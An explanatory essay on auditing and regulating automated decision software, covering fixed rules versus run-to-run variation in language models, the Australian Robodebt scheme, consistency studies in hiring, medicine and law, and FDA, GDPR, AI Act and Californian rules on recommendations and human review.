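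When the model is nearly certain about a routine case, one recommendation with its probability is usually enough. When the model is uncertain, a short list is better, with the most likely option first and a probability beside each. If the list would run to dozens of options, as it did for the distorted photographs, the system should probably make no recommendation and flag the case as unfamiliar.

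Beginners and hurried users have more trouble with long lists than experienced people do, but they are also more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A hospital could show beginners and hurried doctors one default and its strongest alternative, with a short note on when the default tends to fail, and let experienced doctors open the full list.

This advice goes beyond what the experiments showed. Most participants were online workers with little at stake, and the recommendations came from classifiers that gave labels without reasons. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph in favour of each option, which might help a doctor compare the options or might make the wrong one harder to reject.

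## Testing, repeating and auditing the two kinds of model

Whether a bank shows its loan officers a single recommendation or scored options, someone may later ask how the software reached a recommendation and whether it would do so again. The OECD warns that a probabilistic model's outcome may be hard to reproduce, which affects both testing and explanation. This is true of most language models but not of a credit-scoring model with fixed weights.

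A tester can measure how often a system goes wrong even when its output varies from run to run. A program that always gives the same output for the same input may still be wrong.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between outputs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under specified different conditions, such as another user or experimental set-up. An auditor can test repeatability by rerunning the woman's application on the bank's server, and reproducibility by rerunning it on the auditor's own computer.

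### What an auditor can check in a fixed rule

An auditor of the first bank can start by reading its program's rule, which allows debt payments of up to 40% of income. If the bank's written policy is to refuse at "40% or more", she will notice that the rule passes a customer who pays €1,000 out of an income of €2,500, whom the bank should refuse under its policy.

She can then cover the rule's branches by choosing test cases that send the program down every possible path. This rule has only two branches, so she might try payments of €1,000 and €1,001 on an income of €2,500. She might also try an income of zero, because the program can't divide by zero. A rule with ten separate yes-or-no conditions has up to 1,024 combinations, but a computer can still test them all.

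Finally, she can replay a past case. If the bank kept the woman's application and the version of the rule from that day, the program will return "refuse" again. The bank can also use replay to test a change before making it, such as a 38% limit. It can run last year's applications through the current and proposed rules and read every case in which the answers differ.

The OECD says only that rule-based models make it comparatively straightforward to find "certain types of errors". None of these checks compares the rule with the customer's actual circumstances. Rerunning the program won't show that the woman's pay varies from month to month, because it uses the same €2,500 each time.

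### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a fixed rule with a similar weakness to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and the news site Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted its overview in *Report – Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The rule worked as follows:

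1. The Department of Human Services obtained each person's income from the tax office, as employers had reported it, and compared it with the income that the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked only part of it.
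4. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the program counted an overpayment. The government then claimed the total as a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims benefit and correctly declares no income. A cleaner earns A$500 every fortnight, claims benefit in 13 fortnights and wrongly declares no income. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

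| | Student | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Actual income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| Debt under the averaging rule | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |

An auditor could follow every step of this arithmetic, test every branch and replay both cases with the same result. One question the OECD suggests for policymakers is whether two similar-looking cases verifiably result in similar outcomes. The student's and the cleaner's cases do, but they look alike because the program has discarded the information that distinguishes them. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the Commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic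 common sense*.

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for their large discrepancies. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

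The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which approved a new settlement for the victims, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, on top of its refunds and an earlier settlement of about A$112 million.

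The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It also found that the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the amounts. Some tribunal members cancelled individual debts, ruling that an average can't prove what someone earned. The department dealt with those cases one by one and kept using the rule.

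The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, also examined the scheme. In April 2017 he reported that its business rules accurately captured the legal requirements and that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers then used his report to answer critics. His review failed partly because officials had misled him about the 2014 legal advice. But a review of the rules also couldn't settle whether the available information was enough to establish a debt, and the annual figure, though accurate, was not enough.

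Ordinary software testing would have found some of Robodebt's other faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Even without any software faults, the program would still have charged the student A$2,600. To find that error, somebody had to compare a sample of the debts with payslips. The department ran pilots in 2015 but launched the full online system without properly evaluating them.

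### Testing by repeated runs

If random sampling or server load can change a system's answer for the same file, one successful test proves little. The tester has to run the system many times and count the failures.

Suppose a bank's language model has no failures in 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

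The calculation requires independent runs, and testers can easily get this wrong. Three hundred runs on the woman's file show how much the answer varies for her, but almost nothing about other customers. If the program is fully repeatable, those 300 runs give no more information than one. If the tester runs 30 files ten times each, and the mistakes depend only on the file, the tester in effect has 30 observations, and the bound is nearly 10%.

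The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. If all 300 files came from customers with fixed salaries, the bound doesn't apply to shift workers. The tester also has to know what counts as a failure. This is straightforward if the model extracts a salary from a payslip, but much harder if it judges whether a loan is wise.

### Two identical applicants

Repeated runs can also reveal unequal treatment when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a system recommends refusal in 70% of runs on the same file. If two people submit identical applications, the probability that one gets a refusal and the other doesn't is

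(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42

If a system recommends refusal in 70% of runs on the same case, two independent runs will give different answers 42% of the time. This figure falls to 9.5% if the system recommends refusal in 95% of runs, and reaches its maximum of 50% when both answers are equally likely.

A log of one run that ends in "refuse" looks the same whether the system refuses that file every time or only sometimes. Even a few reruns can miss this variation, because five runs on the 70% file all agree about 17% of the time, and ten runs about 3% of the time.

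The bank could run each file 11 times and use the majority answer. This would take 11 times as much computing, and two identical applicants would still get different answers about 14% of the time. The bank could also fix the random seed, so that both always get the same answer if nothing else changes. That treats them equally, but the choice of seed may have decided the result. An auditor who replays the file with that seed will get a perfect match and no sign that the result was close, so she has to change the seed to see the variation.

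### Disagreement in hiring

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, measured this kind of variation in software that screens job applications. They paired public job postings with invented résumés and compared two procedures. In the simpler one, a language model reads the posting and the résumé once and gives two scores, one from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's. The application goes forward if the scores average at least 0.75. In the other, one agent represents the candidate and another the employer, and they exchange messages before fixed rules determine the outcome.

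The researchers ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline applications. The table shows how many applications got different results in different runs.

| Procedure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, original cutoff | 2 (1%) | 5 (3%) |
| One call, lower cutoff | 15 (8%) | 14 (7%) |
| Two agents | 28 (15%) | 21 (11%) |

The single call looks stable at its original cutoff, but that is partly because it rejected nearly everyone. With GPT-5.5, only 26 of the 573 decisions were passes. To match the number of applications that passed with two agents, Gao and Jiang applied a cutoff of 0.59 to the same stored scores. The number of changed results then rose from 2 to 15. A supplier could therefore report very little disagreement by setting a cutoff that few applicants' scores come near.

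Gao and Jiang also took the applications that each procedure had passed all three times, using the lower cutoff for the single call, and ran that procedure on them three more times. Of the 56 applications that two agents had selected, 45 passed all three new runs, as did 60 of the 71 selected by the single call. So 15% to 20% of apparently settled cases failed at least one new run. The résumés were fictional, so the experiment can't show which decisions were right.

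Totals can hide such changes. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 selected research papers from the same 1,131 records twice. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, a difference of only 16, but its decision changed on 94 records.

### Disagreement in medicine

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports a test in which each model recommended a treatment four times for each of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. Later recommendations differed from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2, 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent than GPT-4o but matched the hospital team's decision for fewer patients (72, compared with 78).

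The design of the system can matter as much as the model. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested a system that works through a medical guideline step by step to judge how urgently patients need care. Across ten runs on each of 50 scenarios, it was right every time for 47. A version that only read the guideline was almost as consistent, but it was right every time for only 43 scenarios and wrong every time for one. A version that searched the web changed its answer on 13 scenarios. Counting disagreements between runs would have revealed the web version's inconsistency, but not the error in the scenario where all ten answers were wrong, because those answers were identical.

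The result also depends on what testers compare. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on sets of clinical questions and scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. In one part of the test, the score stayed the same on about 71% of questions, but the answer stayed the same on only 30%. For agents that act, *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) argues that testers should compare the medical orders the agent issues, including their content and destination. Two runs could produce equally sensible notes while one sends an order to the wrong place or never sends it.

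Some tests find little variation. In 82% of the clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, a typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs. Doctors vary too. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians graded the urgency of data from patients monitored at home, and each later regraded 20 of their own cases. They repeated their first grade 76% of the time on average, ranging from 55% to 95%. Any two clinicians agreed on about 60% of cases. The paper's AI agent gave the same grade in all five runs for 83% of cases.

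A hospital that objects to software because its answers vary should therefore compare it with its own staff. Inconsistency among staff doesn't excuse the software, because a patient is no better off if a doctor might have been equally inconsistent. But requiring software to always give the same answer seems to set a higher standard than hospitals now meet.

### Disagreement in law

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 American appeal cases into short questions about which of two parties should win. They chose only cases in which one judge had dissented, so all were difficult. They asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 did not always name the same winner on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

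These models date from 2024, and easier questions would presumably produce less disagreement. The percentages also can't be compared directly with the hiring results, because the answer has more chances to change when there are more runs. If a system gives its usual answer 95% of the time, three runs will all agree 86% of the time, but 20 runs will all agree only 36%.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would find nothing wrong with it, and would have to run the model again to learn that it could have defended the other side equally well.

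### The records an audit needs

An auditor reconstructing a recommendation needs to know what happened at each step from the input to the person's decision. The table uses the second bank's loan as an example, on the assumption that the bank's software simulates possible futures with random numbers.

| Record | Example | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2 | Whether the software has changed since |
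| Input | The application as the software received it, with pay of €2,500 | Whether information was wrong or missing |
| Settings and random seed | 1,000 simulated futures, seed 1184 | Whether the same run gives the same result |
| Full scores | 12%, 9% and 5% | How close the other options came |
| Decision rule and threshold | Largest loan with a risk below 10% | Whether the estimate or the limit excluded an option |
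| Options shown | €20,000 over seven years, without the 9% | What the officer could have known |
| Person's choice | The officer offered the smaller loan | Whether he followed the recommendation |

In the hiring experiment, Gao and Jiang stored the full scores, so they could work out what the single call would have decided at any other cutoff without running the model again. They couldn't do this for every application in the two-agent procedure. Its software rejected 203 of the 600 applications before the agents exchanged any messages, because the résumés listed too few of the required skills. Those applications have no messages or scores, so only new runs could show what the agents would have decided.

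The model version is hard to recover later. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* describes a test in which the models answered each question once, in February 2026. The researchers decided against repeating it months later because the companies might have updated the models, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of an update from random variation. A bank that rents a model has the same difficulty. Even with the version and the seed, it can't recreate the other customers' requests that the server was handling at the time, so it should store the original output as well as what it needs to repeat the run.

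These records all describe a single run. To learn how much the recommendations vary, the bank could take a random sample of recent files each month, run each one ten times and keep every result. The bank would also need evidence from outside the system, such as payslips or later defaults, to find mistakes the software makes every time.

The OECD's questions for policymakers include what measures make a system's datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and whether the system changes significantly when developers train it on variations of the data. The questions don't specify how many runs to make or how much disagreement to accept. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government departments make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated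 decisions.

Publishing the rule works well for a system like Robodebt, because an outside expert who read the line about averaging could have objected to it at once. She would learn much less about how a language model treats a particular file by reading its code and instructions, so she would also need permission to run it repeatedly. Any auditor also depends on honest answers from the organisation. After what had happened to the Ombudsman, the Commission recommended that departments be legally required to use their best endeavours to assist his investigations.

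## How the law treats single recommendations and scores

Whether an organisation must keep such records or explain a recommendation depends on which laws cover its software. In the United States, these requirements have depended, for some medical software, on whether it shows a doctor one recommendation or several. European and Californian rules depend more on how heavily people rely on an output and whether they can judge it.

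### Four criteria for medical software

American law generally treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which means that its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists the four criteria that such software must meet:

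1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

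A program that names skin conditions from photographs fails the first criterion no matter how many conditions it lists. Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

Software that offers a list of options can also fail the fourth criterion. One of the FDA's examples is software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks depression treatments for a doctor. The doctor can't review the basis for the ranking because the software doesn't supply the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. The software is therefore a device.

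### One output or a list

The third criterion made the number of recommendations important. An earlier version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, issued in September 2022, treated "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" as failing that criterion. A list of options could pass, ranked or not. For example, software could show a doctor several treatments for an irregular heartbeat in order of priority, but software that named only one treatment was a device.

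The FDA's reason was automation bias. It argued that people who see a single output are more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information. They may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

At a webinar the following month, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a lawyer asked how many options a list needed. An FDA official gave no fixed number, saying it could be "a couple, a few" or a long list. She thought that a recommendation to do nothing would count as a single output if it appeared alone.

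The FDA also counted a risk score as a specific output. Software that displayed "12% risk of stroke" failed the third criterion, as did software that displayed "prescribe drug A", although a probability leaves the choice of treatment open. In practice the agency made an exception for simple calculators that doctors routinely use, such as those that compute risk scores from clinical guidelines. It had already said in a separate policy, which the 2022 guidance left in place, that it would not enforce the device rules against them.

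This test depended on what the software displayed and very little on the type of model behind it. Another official said at the webinar that even deep neural networks could qualify for the exemption. A neural network that ranked three drugs could therefore be exempt, while a one-line "if this, then that" rule that named one drug could not. For the patient with condition X, Y or Z, software that showed only "A" would have failed the third criterion, but software that showed "A, B, C" could have passed, even without figures.

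### The objection about artificial choices

Software makers objected that sometimes only one option is medically appropriate. Suppose a guideline recommends a single antibiotic for an infection, and the patient has no allergies or other reason to avoid it. To stay exempt, a developer might add a second antibiotic that no specialist would choose. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the complaint as being that the FDA forced developers to "engineer artificial choice".

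The CDS Coalition, a group that includes software developers, medical societies and patient advocates, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. Fox reported in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition wanted the agency to confirm that exempt software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The coalition also argued that the FDA had no record of harm from such software to justify the restriction. In April 2024 the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which oversees health policy, complained in a letter to the FDA that the guidance threatened to undermine useful tools.

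The FDA rejected the petition on 17 January 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency relied partly on the Cures Act's use of the plural "recommendations". This argument is weak because software that gives one recommendation for each of a thousand patients also provides recommendations, and under a general rule of federal law, plural words include the singular unless the context suggests otherwise.

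A better argument for the FDA's rule is that it still allowed single recommendations. It only required the makers of software that gives them to meet the standards for medical devices, which may include showing that the software is safe and effective. That seems reasonable if doctors are likely to follow the recommendation without checking it.

But counting options is a poor way to find out whether they will. In the experiments with photographs, extra suggestions improved accuracy only slightly. If an inferior antibiotic were listed only to satisfy a regulator, a tired doctor could choose it by mistake.

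### "Clinically appropriate"

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Under the new version, a specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria.

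The FDA still considers such software a device. Its makers rely on a policy that the agency can change without a new law, whereas software that meets all four criteria is exempt by statute.

The FDA pairs examples of single outputs that it will leave alone with similar ones that it intends to regulate. The table shows five pairs.

| Left alone | Regulated |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same estimate for the next 24 hours |
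| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does this for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
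| Shows one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from scans or heart traces |

Risk scores therefore have a much easier route to market than in 2022, if the decision isn't urgent and the inputs are well-established medical information. The FDA still considers that they fail the third criterion. It describes both risk estimates in the left column as meeting "all criteria except for Criterion 3" in its slides for a March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

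The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The National Law Review, a legal news site, adds that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

The examples don't settle the question. According to the FDA's slides, the regulated versions fail because of their inputs or because the decision is urgent, and in one case also because the software directs the doctor's judgement. None fails because a second option was appropriate. Some of the approved examples fit the phrase badly. A 12% risk isn't one of several treatment options. Another example is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes account of the patient's preferences, which suggests that more than one plan could be appropriate for the same illness.

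The diagnosis example comes closest to a definition, because it allows a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a developer still has to decide what probability counts as "highly improbable", and whether a dangerous condition such as meningitis needs a stricter limit.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns developers that the change does not permit every single output. Software that shows only one recommendation still fails the third criterion if other appropriate recommendations exist. For the patient with three possible treatments, treatment A's expected benefit was only one point higher than B's, so software that printed only "A" would probably not qualify for the new policy.

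Whether software is regulated as a device can depend heavily on how its output is worded. In 2022 the FDA described software that named a specific chemotherapy drug, based on a patient's diagnosis and biopsy, as a device. The 2026 guidance's examples of fully exempt software include a program that uses the same kind of information to identify a patient as part of the group for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. A doctor may see little difference between "use drug X" and "this patient qualifies for drug X".

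The FDA has also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, on independent review. It has dropped the passage contrasting a single output with a list of options, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out. Developers should now explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it works and how well it performed in tests. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing data. The FDA wants the most important information to come first, to avoid overloading the doctor.

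This is a better response to automation bias than a minimum of two options, because a doctor can use the information to find a mistake if she has time to read it. The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

The agency reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026 to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions under the third criterion. At the end of May, however, *Step 6*, a page of the FDA's online guide for developers, still gave the 2022 reading and included risk scores among the outputs that fail. In early September 2026 the FDA's website still listed the January version as final.

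### When a credit score is a decision

European data protection law has no rule about how many options a system presents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

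A lender might try to avoid these restrictions by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and supplies it to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

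The Court disagreed and held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court reasoned that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made a decision. The bank had made the decision, but couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

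If the woman's bank had bought its 12% figure from an agency and refused everyone above 10%, the agency's calculation would be a decision in law, although the OECD would call it an output. It probably wouldn't be a decision in law if loan officers treated the figure as one fact among many and often lent to people with higher scores. The legal status of the probability therefore depends on how the agency's customers use it.

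The Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and reliance would be hard to measure. If officers refuse 95 of 100 applicants with bad scores, they may be following the scores, or they may have noticed the same debts that lowered them. A bank could find out by comparing refusals with and without the score, withholding it in a random half of cases as the trial in Dane County did with its risk assessment.

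Article 22 may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword it as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. The new wording would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that became law in 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it. It would make it easier for lenders to justify the decisions that the SCHUFA judgment covers, but it wouldn't reverse the judgment, because it doesn't change what counts as a decision.

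### Explaining the logic

If a score is an automated decision, the person scored has a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient in an automated assessment.

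The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that an agency could instead tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

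For the first bank's 40% rule, that explanation takes one sentence: "We would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been €50 lower." This is more useful to the woman than "refuse" or a page of formulas.

A statistical model can usually produce many similar sentences. The second bank's estimate might fall below 10% if the woman earned €200 more, owed €3,000 less or had held her job for another two years. Somebody has to choose which to tell her, and a company could choose one that is true but useless, such as that the estimate would be lower if she were ten years older. She also can't tell from the sentence how reliable the estimate is. If a second model would have put her risk at 14% instead of 9%, she could learn a lot about the logic of one model without learning that the other exists.

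Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The authority or court can therefore see the weights even if the applicant never does. A national law can't simply exclude all trade secrets from disclosure.

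### Accuracy and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for high-risk systems such as credit-scoring software. Three of its articles cover the measures that the OECD mentions and the person who has to use them:

- *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the level of accuracy and robustness that users can expect, and the circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.
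- *Article 14* requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations to a human decision maker.
- *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies.

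None of these articles requires several options or a confidence figure for each case. A supplier could state in the manual that its model's AUROC is 0.78 and show the loan officer only "No". The AUROC measures how well the model ranks thousands of borrowers, so it wouldn't help the officer tell whether this applicant is close to the limit. It is arguable whether he could then "correctly interpret" the output, as Article 14 requires. A cautious bank would show him the 12% and the 10% limit.

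The Act doesn't set minimum levels of accuracy or robustness either. That is understandable, because 90% accuracy might be excellent for predicting defaults and terrible for reading payslips. But suppliers can also choose a flattering metric. For example, average accuracy would satisfy the word "accuracy" while possibly hiding from a hospital how many melanomas the system misses. Article 15 also doesn't specify how often a language model may change its answer to the same file and still count as consistent. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details.

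The Act aims only to make the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning can make an officer aware of it, but the officer may still accept every recommendation. Other provisions strengthen the requirement. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, even if a human made the decision.

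The articles on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as many medical devices. Banks and their customers therefore can't yet rely on these requirements, although the GDPR already applies.

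### Harmful rules outside the Act

The first bank's program may not have to meet them. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically according to rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, apply this exclusion to basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. A program that refuses a loan above 40% of income fits that description.

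The averaging rule behind Robodebt would also fall outside the Act if a European government used it. Yet staff who understood the system's limits and had the authority to reverse its results, as the Act requires for the systems it covers, might have cancelled some of the unlawful debts.

The exclusion is defensible because without it the Act might cover every spreadsheet and payroll program, and because an inspector can read a fixed rule without the documentation that a neural network needs. Other laws also apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, so it restricts the first bank's refusal if nobody reviews it. Courts can also find a government's rule unlawful without deciding whether it is AI. But those laws don't require anyone to test the rule beforehand or state how often it is wrong.

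The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. The Commission counts some expert systems as AI, such as early programs that diagnosed diseases by reasoning from knowledge that specialists had encoded. Such a program may consist of hundreds of handwritten rules, so software can fall under the Act even if people wrote all its rules. Its classification depends on whether it reasons from the rules or merely executes them, and developers could disagree about which a given program does.

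The guidelines also place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition, because these don't go beyond basic data processing. Yet many credit scores come from logistic regression, and the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a lender that uses a traditional scorecard could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, even if its customers face the same refusals as customers of a lender that uses a neural network.

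A policymaker who listed a government's systems with the OECD's framework, which covers handwritten rules, would include programs that the AI Act leaves out.

### California's test for the reviewer

California regulates automated decisions through the person who reviews the output. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. These include decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending and health care. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result and, in many cases, let people opt out.

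These duties apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

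Suppose a company's software scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter rejects everyone below 60. If she doesn't know what the score measures, or hasn't seen the applications, her clicking "reject" doesn't legally count as human involvement. If she understands the score, reads the applications and can pass any applicant regardless of score, the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

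An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. This test resembled the one in the SCHUFA judgment, but the agency removed it in 2025 before adopting the final rules. A competent recruiter who agrees with the score in 98 cases out of 100 could therefore keep her company outside the Californian rules, while in Europe the same pattern might make the score itself an automated decision.

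The regulations do not fully cover the loan example, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of what a bank holds about its borrowers. The definition may therefore matter more to employers and landlords than to banks.

### What each test can catch

The four approaches cover different parts of the process from an output to a decision, and organisations could try to satisfy each of them without improving the decision.

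| Rule | What it depends on | A cheap attempt to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2022 reading | Whether the screen shows one output or several | Add an option that no doctor would choose |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | Write a policy that calls the score "one factor among many" |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Whether people can interpret, question and override the output | Put accuracy figures and a warning in a manual |
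| California's definition | Whether the reviewer understands the output, considers other information and can change the result | Train reviewers, then give them 30 seconds for each file |

The number of options is the easiest to check, since an inspector needs only a screenshot, but it is also the least informative. A doctor may think carefully about a single recommendation, or may choose the first item on a list without reading the rest.

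To measure how much people rely on a score, an inspector needs records of what they did with it. If their decisions nearly always match the score, that is a reason to investigate, but it can't prove poor oversight, because the score may be right nearly every time. The test also doesn't measure whether reviewers have good reasons for departing from the score. An officer who ignored it at random would rely on it very little and make worse decisions.

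The reviewer's ability to judge comes closest to what oversight requires, and California law, the AI Act and the FDA's fourth criterion all depend on it. European data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR in a similar way. Their guidelines say that the article still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

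A reviewer's ability is difficult to establish from documents. A training certificate shows only that he attended a course, and a job description may give him authority that his manager discourages him from using. A regulator could learn more by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to his test files and counting how many he corrects. None of the four rules requires this.
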